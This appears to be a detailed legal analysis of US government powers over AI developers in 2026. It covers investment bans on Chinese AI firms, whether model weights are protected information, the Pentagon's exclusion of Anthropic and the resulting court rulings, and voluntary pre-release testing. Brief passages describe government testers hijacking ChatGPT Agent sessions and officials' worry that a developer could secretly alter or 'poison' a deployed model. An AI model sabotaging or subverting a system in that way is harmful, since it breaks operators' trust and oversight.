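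The new power does not depend on an emergency. Under IEEPA alone, a president could have ended the programme by revoking Biden's order or not renewing the emergency. Now a president can drop the bans or grant exemptions in the national interest, but the Treasury must still require notifications until Congress changes the law or the Act's seven-year term ends in December 2032. The DPA's expiry date of 11 December 2026 should not affect the new power, because the clause that ends most of the DPA lists the titles it covers and Title VIII isn't among them.

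In return, investors got better ways to challenge the Treasury. The department must take public comments on its rules, and investors can contest those rules under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), although DPA rules are normally exempt from it. The Treasury also has the burden of proof in enforcement cases. Congress stated that the new title does not take away any of the president's powers under IEEPA, so the government can still use that statute. A separate section, Latham & Watkins notes, authorises but does not require IEEPA sanctions on certain foreign persons linked to China who operate in its defence or surveillance sectors.

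The Treasury used its new power on 22 October 2026, when it proposed to ban investment in Chinese developers of any AI system, which the administration calls a "super intelligence system". WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) explains that the ban would replace the current tiers, so it would also cover the developer of the 7-billion-parameter model. According to Wiseman and Tang's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026), the rule would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, such as buying listed shares. Comments are due on 7 December.

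Opponents could argue that Congress expected two tiers for AI, because it listed AI systems under both "prohibited" and "notifiable" technology. They could add that Congress told the Treasury to set technical limits "as reasonably needed for national security purposes", and that a ban on investing in a chatbot for ordering noodles does not obviously meet that standard. The government would reply that Congress must have foreseen that bans might replace notices, because the statute excuses investors from notification whenever the Treasury has chosen to prohibit a deal. The government has the better reading of the text, but the Treasury will still need a reasoned explanation for covering trivial systems.

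### The exemption that saved TikTok

In 1988 Congress added the Berman Amendment to IEEPA to stop presidents from using sanctions to keep out foreign books and films, and in 1994 it strengthened the amendment. The amendment forbids the president to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format or medium. Its examples include publications, films, photographs, artworks, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds. It does not protect some exports that the government controls on other grounds, such as national security.

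In 2020, the exemption defeated Trump's attempt to restrict TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. He signed an order against the app that August, relying on the emergency over technology declared in Executive Order 13873. The Commerce Department then told app stores to stop offering TikTok and other American companies to stop providing the hosting and network services it needed. The government's lawyers argued that these measures restricted business dealings between companies and did not target users' videos.

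Two trial judges rejected that argument. In *TikTok v. Trump*, Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the app-store ban in September and the other restrictions in December. In *Marland v. Trump*, brought by people who made a living from their videos, Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia blocked the restrictions in October. Both found that the videos were informational materials and that banning the services that carry them would at least indirectly regulate their import and export.

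In these preliminary rulings, the judges decided only that the challengers were likely to win. Biden withdrew the order in June 2021 and the government dropped its appeals, so no appeals court settled the point. In 2024, Congress passed a new statute that could force TikTok's sale or shut it out of the US. IEEPA's exemption did not limit that statute, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

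### Are models informational materials?

The exemption most plausibly covers a model's answers. If an American asks a model on a server in Beijing for a summary of Chinese tax law, the reply is a text that crosses the border, much like a news wire feed. Legion Legaltech, which sued over the June letter, argued that Anthropic's models and their outputs qualify, and this is at least arguable according to the Harvard essay.

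The government would answer that the model writes the text to order, and that the Treasury's sanctions rules generally limit the exemption to material fully created before the transaction. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), an appeals court accepted that limit in the case of a chemical engineer who had sold software and advice to Iran. But the limit is not in the statute, and the court relied on *Chevron* deference, which no longer exists. The decision remains a precedent in its own circuit, but judges elsewhere could reject the limit on the ground that it would also remove protection from a newspaper article commissioned by a reader.

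Access to a model is harder to classify. The TikTok rulings suggest that a ban on accounts or app downloads is an indirect ban on the information that users receive through them. That reasoning fits a chatbot fairly well, but it fits much less well when a company connects the model to its network and lets it write and run code, because the company is then buying mostly work rather than information. A court could sensibly protect access to the chatbot and let the government ban the second use, even if the same model runs both.

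Model weights are the hardest case for IEEPA's exemption for information. They are published files of numbers that researchers download and study, and Congress protected information regardless of format. But people rarely read weights to learn what they express. They run them, as they run antivirus software, and the government banned Kaspersky's antivirus software under the same emergency it had invoked unsuccessfully against TikTok. The statute's mention of CD-ROMs does not settle whether weights are covered, since in 1994 a CD-ROM could contain either an encyclopaedia or a program. Weights that a developer has published for anyone to read and alter seem somewhat closer to a publication than Kaspersky's software was, but no court appears to have decided the question.

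### An order against Chinese open-weight models

Moonshot, Alibaba and other Chinese companies publish the weights of strong models, such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, for anyone to download. American officials accuse Chinese developers of building some of their models by distilling American ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reported. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare.

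Some of the measures under discussion would not stop Americans from using these models. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. As of mid-October, the government had still not listed the Chinese open-weight developers over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The list mainly restricts what Americans may supply to a company, so listing a developer would not by itself make it illegal to run a model the developer has already published.

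Suppose the president signs an IEEPA order forbidding anyone in the United States to download, host or use the weights of any Chinese model. Meeting the emergency requirement would be the easy part. If the stated danger was hidden flaws or sabotage in the models, the president could rely on the emergency declared in 2019 in Executive Order 13873. If the purpose was to punish distillation, a new declaration would be safer, because the 2019 emergency concerns vulnerabilities in the technology Americans use, not the theft of American technology.

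The foreign interest is harder to establish. A company that pays Moonshot to use a model on Moonshot's servers is plainly dealing with a foreigner, but a company in Iowa that downloaded the weights last year may pay Moonshot nothing and send it no data. The government would argue that Moonshot still has an interest in the weights because it holds the copyright and licenses them on conditions, and IEEPA covers "any interest". But it is uncertain whether copyright protects weights, and the argument is weaker still if the Iowa company has retrained the model and uses its own version.

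The government could try to strengthen its case by banning downloads, where the foreign connection is clearest. The Berman Amendment also applies most directly there, because a download from a Chinese developer is an import. A ban only on using copies already in the country would be easier to defend against the amendment, since output that a server in Iowa produces for a user in Iowa never crosses a border, but the foreign interest would then be at its weakest. A total ban would have to survive both objections, and it would probably fail at least in part.

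It would also be hard to enforce. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Officials could pressure cloud companies and the large websites that distribute models, but not everyone who has a copy on a laptop.

A narrower order would be much more likely to hold up. Commerce could use Executive Order 13873 to stop operators of power grids, hospitals and telephone networks from running Chinese models that still receive updates or support from their developers, or that send data to China. The developer would then have a continuing interest in the arrangement, and Commerce could point to a specific risk of sabotage. It would also be regulating software that controls important machinery, unlike the books and films Congress wanted to protect.

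## Excluding or compelling a supplier: procurement law and priority orders

IEEPA gives the president little power over an American developer whose customers are American. A developer that sells to the government is more exposed, because the government can set terms, stop buying and sometimes make its contractors stop too. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to drop two limits on the military use of its Claude models. When Anthropic refused, the department excluded the company under two statutes. By the end of September, one court had struck down the first exclusion and another had upheld the second.

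### A contract with two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin sets out the history in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in Anthropic's favour. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

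That autumn the two sides began negotiating over a new Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, weapons that attack people without a human decision). It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI can do with data about Americans when they wrote surveillance law.

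The Pentagon's position was also reasonable. Congress, the courts and the president already decide what the military may do, and officials did not want a supplier adding its own rules. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic relied on its usage policy for its two limits and had no technical means of enforcing them. A developer can restrict a model by training it to refuse certain requests, by running software that blocks them, or by having customers agree not to make them. On Claude Gov, the monitoring software could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts.

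Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon or the Pentagon's affiliates. He might instead use the DPA to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

Judge Lin later treated these threats as contradictory, because one implied that Anthropic was essential to national security and the other that it was a danger. But both can be true, since a military has good reason to worry about a supplier it depends on and cannot control. The two threats did need very different legal grounds, and Hegseth never carried out the threat to use the DPA.

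### What a priority order can demand

Title I of the DPA (50 U.S.C. 4511) lets the president require that contracts or orders for national defence take priority over all others. The president can also make any person capable of performing such an order accept it, "for the purpose of assuring such priority". A second power lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Both powers, like the reporting power in section 705, expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends them.

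The Commerce Department's regulations have made the first power routine. An official puts a rating on an order, and the supplier must fill that order before any unrated one. The Pentagon rates hundreds of thousands of orders a year, and few cause disputes. The threat to Anthropic was unusual because "using the DPA" could have meant three different demands.

The Pentagon would have a strong legal case for demanding priority delivery of an existing AI product. If Anthropic were short of computing power and the Pentagon wanted more of Claude Gov on its existing terms, a rated order under the Defense Production Act could make Anthropic serve the Pentagon before its commercial customers. The Act covers products and the services that go with them, so a hosted AI model very probably qualifies. The Act would also protect Anthropic if a commercial customer sued over the delay. But such an order would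 not have helped the Pentagon in February, because Anthropic was already willing to supply Claude and the dispute was about the terms.

Hegseth wanted Anthropic to deliver Claude without the usage limits, and the law is unsettled on whether the government could compel this. The government could argue that the president decides which orders are "necessary or appropriate" for defence, and that an order for Claude with an "all lawful uses" clause is one of them. Anthropic would not have had to change the model. It would only have had to stop objecting to how the military used it, just as makers of rifles and trucks have no say over the military's targets.

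Anthropic would have had two good arguments against a rated order. First, the statute lets the government make a company accept an order so as to assure its priority, and no other customer was ahead of the Pentagon. Second, Commerce's regulations (15 C.F.R. 700.13) let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", and Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work had always contained the two limits. Government lawyers would reply that "terms of sale" means things like price and delivery, and that Anthropic had loosened so much of its policy for the Pentagon that the rest was hardly "regularly established".

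Commerce could try to avoid that argument by rewriting the regulation or by issuing a directive, a formal instruction to a company to take or refrain from particular actions. Neither would fix the problem with the statute. Under the current rules, Anthropic would have had a somewhat stronger case than the government, although a judge who believed that troops in combat needed Claude might well have disagreed.

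Removing a clause from a contract does not change how a model behaves. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and its suppliers to fix this. If Claude Gov had refused to help select targets, the Pentagon would have needed Anthropic to train a different model.

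The government's case is weak here. The regulations let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply, and a version of Claude without safety training is arguably such an item. Title I governs who gets a company's products first and has no provision for making a company design new ones. It also excludes employment contracts, so the government could not have used it to stop Anthropic's researchers from resigning.

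The best precedent for the government is from March 2020, when Trump used Title I to direct that General Motors accept and prioritise orders for ventilators, which it had never made. But General Motors was already preparing to build another company's design, and it did not challenge the order in court. An order to retrain a model would be much more intrusive. It would also raise free-speech questions that the ventilator order did not, because the government could be accused of dictating the content of the model's answers.

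### The ban and the paperwork

On the afternoon of 27 February, Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and some others would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred Amazon, which sells services to the military, from selling computing power to Anthropic.

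The legal documents came afterwards. On Monday 2 March Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Amodei, signed a four-page memorandum on the risk. Hegseth made the formal determinations the next day, and Anthropic received notice of them on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying "I think we are very close here". Later in the week the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

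Michael argued in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought someone had crossed its red lines. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's part in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports that Anthropic filed in court identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

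On 9 March, Anthropic sued in San Francisco and filed a separate petition with the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. It needed both because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and Congress had assigned challenges under them to different courts.

### Two statutes with the same label

Both statutes let the government exclude a source of information technology that poses a "supply chain risk", but they define the risk differently. Congress passed the older one, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, in the defence policy act for fiscal 2011. Lawfare recounts that a foreign intelligence service had already broken into the Pentagon's classified networks through malware on a USB drive. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

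| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Defense Department | The head of any executive agency |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
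| Products covered | Technology for national security systems | Most information technology, including cloud services |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none | Notice and 30 days to respond, which the agency can postpone in an emergency |
| Findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Report to Congress | Yes, including the alternatives considered | Yes |
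| Court | A district court, under the APA | Only the D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days |

Neither statute lets an agency bar its contractors from doing unrelated business with the excluded company. A defence contractor that has to remove Claude from a targeting system could still use it to write advertisements.

Section 3252 also bars courts from reviewing the action if the Pentagon restricts disclosure of its determination. Lawfare argued in advance that Anthropic had several ways around this bar, including that it may block review only of the decision to keep information secret. The Pentagon's basis for relying on secrecy was weak anyway, because it filed its entire record on the public docket.

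### The San Francisco ruling

Judge Lin blocked all three measures (Trump's directive, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation) with a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 27 August she gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims.

Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity, which he posted on social media, was the easiest to decide. The government conceded that no statute authorised it and asked the court to assume that Hegseth had not meant what he wrote. Lin replied that the post said "effective immediately", that Hegseth had never withdrawn it, and that the Pentagon could enforce it quietly by denying further contracts to companies that ignored it. Such a post can therefore be a final agency action that a court can set aside.

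The designation failed because Anthropic did not fit the definition. The verbs in section 3252 describe covert, hostile acts, but Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. The Pentagon had also stopped defending its most alarming claim, that Anthropic could reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and did not answer the evidence against it. The government argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. But it conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque, which left officials' distrust of Anthropic as the only reason to treat it differently.

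The Pentagon also skipped steps. Its own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but it used one from Michael, who ran research and was negotiating the contract. It did not discuss alternatives to exclusion in its letters to Congress. Lin also found that the official reasons were probably a pretext, since officials wrote the justification one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

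### The finding of retaliation

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing someone for protected speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the measures. The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures without the speech. Only the reason for the measures was seriously in doubt, although the government also argued that a negotiating position is not speech.

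The best evidence came from the Pentagon's own documents. Michael wrote that the risk had "escalated" during the negotiations, partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". An official worried about sabotage has little reason to mention a supplier's press interviews. Hegseth's post accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric".

Lin also relied on timing, which is weaker evidence. The ban came the day after Amodei's public statement, but Anthropic also refused the clause in that statement, and the deadline for accepting it expired on the day of the ban. A government that cared only about the clause would have acted on the same date. Lin's better point was that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's restrictions for the previous two years, and the record contained no mention of a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

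Courts usually give the government more latitude when it acts as an employer or a customer. Lin held that this more lenient test did not apply, because customers do not organise boycotts or bar a company from every agency. She also held that Anthropic would have won even under that test. She found a breach of due process as well, because the designation damaged Anthropic's reputation and took away its right to compete for government work, and the Pentagon had shown no emergency that prevented it from hearing the company first.

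Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using Claude. Anthropic had cited procurement statutes only in passing, and a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. Her judgment on the presidential directive therefore rests on retaliation and due process. A president whose reasons were unrelated to speech would have a much better chance of defending an order to stop buying a product.

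Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued against the decision for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration. Thayer, who also filed a brief for the government in Washington, accepted that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review, but thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a strong reason not to buy from the supplier, and Lin's order expressly lets the Pentagon choose another one. But it doesn't explain why the State Department and the housing finance regulator also had to stop using Claude.

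### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion under section 4713 while the case went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a war. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the judges also called the case's questions "novel and difficult" and asked both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

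On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny reports that they began with the statute's words "any person" and "manipulate", reasoning that Anthropic shapes what Claude will and won't do, and could do so in a way that denies the Pentagon a function it wants. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

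This also defeated Anthropic's argument that it had no remote switch. The company trains each new version of Claude, and Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". As for less intrusive measures, Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude.

The majority did not decide whether the Pentagon should have given notice before the exclusion, because it thought any error was harmless. The Pentagon had sent its supporting material on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to reconsider. The majority rejected the due-process claim because the Pentagon needed to act quickly and could hear from Anthropic afterwards. It agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term,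 not for its views on regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and so covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, the Act does not apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would face the same choice between obeying the Secretary and becoming a security threat.

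The dissent's argument is stronger, though the question is fairly close. The majority reasonably relies on the change in wording. In 2011 Congress wrote "adversary" and "subvert", and in 2018 it wrote "any person" and "manipulate", which presumably means something broader. But if any manipulation counts, whatever its motive, then "maliciously" is redundant, because the definition would already cover every unwanted function that a supplier introduces. Henderson's reading still makes the 2018 wording broader, since "any person" extends the Act beyond foreign enemies to, say, a dishonest American supplier, but it takes the list of verbs to require dishonesty. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats.

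The majority's treatment of notice is harder to defend. A supplier that can respond only after the Secretary has announced that "this decision is final" is unlikely to change anyone's mind, so its failure to do so shows little about what an earlier hearing would have achieved. The 180-day removal period also weakens the claim of urgency, though the Pentagon could answer that it had to stop new work with Claude immediately, even if it needed months to replace what it had already installed.

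### How both rulings can stand

The rulings concern different exclusions under different statutes. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252. A San Francisco trial judge has no power over a section 4713 exclusion, and the D.C. Circuit was not hearing an appeal from San Francisco.

The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them. It cannot enforce the section 3252 designation or Hegseth's wider boycott, and the agencies covered by Lin's order cannot rely on Trump's directive to avoid Anthropic. Many contractors may still be cautious. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely.

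The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Hegseth made both determinations on the same day, after the same dispute, and Michael's memorandum figured in both cases. Lin concluded that Anthropic's speech was a substantial cause, and the D.C. Circuit concluded that it was not. They differed partly because Lin was also judging the two social-media posts and a government-wide ban, which look much more like punishment than a decision about Pentagon software does. She also took Michael's friendly email of 4 March as evidence of pretext. But a judge who accepted all of Lin's findings about motive would have struggled to uphold the section 4713 exclusion.

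Lin and Katsas also disagree about future versions of Claude. Lin thought they posed no urgent risk, because the Pentagon tests each one and decides whether to install it. Katsas thought that refusing updates was no real protection. Both are right about the facts, since the Pentagon can turn down a new model but would be using an outdated one within a few months. The same is true with every other AI supplier, so this is a better reason for the Pentagon to want a supplier it trusts than for considering Anthropic uniquely dangerous.

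### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its main argument, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), is that the majority's rule gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions, including the D.C. Circuit's own.

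The obvious candidate for such a conflict is *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, which the D.C. Circuit decided on 18 August. The court held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai notice and a chance to reply before labelling it a "Chinese military company". Lin relied heavily on *Hesai*. It would be odd to deny an American company with a Top Secret clearance the same opportunity, unless the Pentagon can show an emergency that was absent in Hesai's case.

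The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings for the executive. Full-court rehearings are rare, so three cases are modest evidence, but the split vote and the conflict over notice make this case a better candidate than most. If the court refuses, Anthropic will have 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

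In the other case, the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit in April without asking for an emergency stay. Both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the Ninth Circuit upholds the finding of retaliation while the D.C. Circuit's ruling remains in place, the Supreme Court will have a stronger reason to hear the dispute.

### Safety limits when the government is the customer

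No developer has a right to sell to the Pentagon on its own terms. Anthropic never claimed one, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, however, a developer that insists on its limits may lose more than the contract, because the Pentagon can also exclude it as a subcontractor. Other companies then have to remove its model from their military work, even if they have no objection to its terms. Anthropic estimated that all the measures together would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

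The ruling may also cover limits that a developer builds into the model itself. Training a model to refuse certain requests shapes its function more directly than a contract clause does. On the majority's reading, a developer that trains its model not to explain how to make nerve agents, and sells it to a military laboratory that studies antidotes, might have "manipulated" the product to "deny" a function. Officials would still need to find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough. Now that the court has approved a "clean break", those findings may not be hard to make.

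Civilian agencies can also use Section 4713. A health or energy secretary could invoke it against a developer that refused a contract term, though it would be harder to argue that a chatbot answering questions about benefits is a matter of national security.

Developers can reduce the risk somewhat. Michael complained that Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to make an exception to a limit. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but to a commander it looked like a veto. A fixed limit that both sides understand from the start is easier to defend than one whose exceptions need the supplier's approval during an operation. A developer could also promise not to withdraw a model during an operation, give early notice of changes in the model's behaviour, and let the customer keep an older version for an agreed period. None of these steps would have satisfied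 Hegseth, but the next developer could cite them as specific, less intrusive measures.

A developer has more legal protection for its public statements than for the contract terms it insists on. Both courts treated advocacy about AI safety as protected speech, but they disagreed about whether it had caused the exclusion. A developer that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons and then signs an "all lawful uses" clause should be safe from exclusion under either ruling. A developer that refuses the clause can expect protection only if it can prove that officials excluded it to punish its speech.

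Future officials probably won't make that as easy to prove as Hegseth and Michael did. They could ask the right under secretary for the risk assessment, give the company its 30 days, record why they rejected milder measures, and leave its press interviews out of the file. As long as the D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713 stands, an exclusion made this way would be very hard to overturn.

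## Asking for pre-release testing: voluntary frameworks and agreements

Officials do not need a statute to accept a developer's offer of access to a model. In return, they can offer things a company could not get elsewhere, such as classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers. Once a model is public, they can test it without asking, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did with DeepSeek's models in 2025. But they can't make a developer hand over an unreleased model or delay its release until they have finished testing it. Since 2023, the Biden and Trump administrations have both tried to secure such access and delays by agreement.

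### From public promises to testing agreements

The Biden administration began by securing voluntary commitments from AI companies. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed up in July 2023, and eight more joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They agreed to have people inside and outside the company test models for dangerous abilities before release, to protect unreleased weights, and to share information about risks. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) states that the companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. No such federal regulations exist, so the commitments apparently still stand on their own terms.

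The companies could choose their own testers, so the commitments did not give the government access. The government gained access in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute test major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and continued the testing. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

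Developers have reason to accept testing voluntarily because it can help them find and fix security flaws. In 2025 OpenAI disclosed that CAISI's testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. By combining them with another attack, the testers could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

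Congress has not passed a law establishing CAISI or giving it any power over developers. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has statutory power to sign contracts and cooperative research agreements. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 also directs NIST to support voluntary standards and testing methods for trustworthy AI (15 U.S.C. 278h-1). Testing a model with the developer's consent falls well within those powers. If the parties use a cooperative research agreement, the government can keep the results confidential for up to five years (15 U.S.C. 3710a), which reassures developers whose competitors might otherwise request them.

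CAISI's position within the administration was less secure. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI had to take down its announcement of the new agreements soon after posting it, while the White House was working out an executive order on the same subject.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed that order on 2 June 2026, and it does not mention CAISI. Section 3 of the text published by the White House gave the work to the Treasury, the Pentagon's National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security's cyber agency, and gave them 60 days to do it. They must consult Commerce through the director of NIST, so CAISI can still contribute if NIST, its parent agency, asks it to. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, notes that a May draft left the Commerce Secretary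 out of the consultations.

The agencies first had to develop a classified benchmark to measure how good a model is at cyber operations, and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached that score, after consulting other officials. Only cyber ability counts under the order, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify.

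The agencies then had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect the developer's secrets. The two sides also choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, mainly so that operators of critical infrastructure can find and fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers have the same tool. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of such models.

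Under the order, the 30 days run up to a model's release to "other trusted partners", though press reports often describe them as running up to the public release. Suppose a developer gives the government a finished model on 1 March. Officials can have it until 31 March, when the trusted partners get access. The order doesn't say how long the partners have the model before its public release, so the public might get it in April or in July. The 30 days were a compromise. According to BGR, the May draft allowed 90, and some people in the industry had wanted 14.

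The administration relies on the section's final clause when critics call this licensing. Under that clause, nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This prevents officials from citing section 3 as authority to license, but it does not forbid licensing under other laws, and a later section preserves agencies' existing statutory authority. Commerce therefore did not breach the order when it imposed an export licence on Anthropic's models ten days later, although the two steps fit together badly.

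### The framework that the White House did not publish

According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said that the framework was complete by the deadline and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August the White House went through the final version with more companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The White House did not let them scan or photograph the document, so participants have had to rely largely on memory. In mid-October, Conner noted in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

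Everything known about the contents therefore comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings. The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the August meeting. It describes a covered model as one that is closed (its developer does not publish the weights), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk. The framework apparently does not define the last two terms, and one source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September summed up the government's definition as "you know what I mean".

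If this account is right, the framework is broader than the order in one way and narrower in another. "National security risk" is wider than cyber ability and could cover a model that designs pathogens. But the order has no exception for open-weight models, while the framework reportedly leaves them out and disclaims any restriction on them after release. Officials are free to ask for less than the order would allow. Still, excluding open-weight models is odd, because published weights can never be withdrawn, whereas a developer can withdraw a closed model in an afternoon, as Anthropic did in June.

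There are practical reasons for excluding open models. The best ones are mostly Chinese, and their developers would have no interest in volunteering for an American review. American developers of open models had also lobbied for the exclusion. A representative of one, Reflection AI, argued for an exemption at a meeting in June, according to Interconnects AI. But officials told the industry in August that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

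Under the reported security terms, the model would spend the 30 days in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and "employees would be limited" in their access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own employees, but it could equally mean the government's. The difference matters because developers use unreleased models in their own research, and a month without the newest one would be a real drawback of cooperating.

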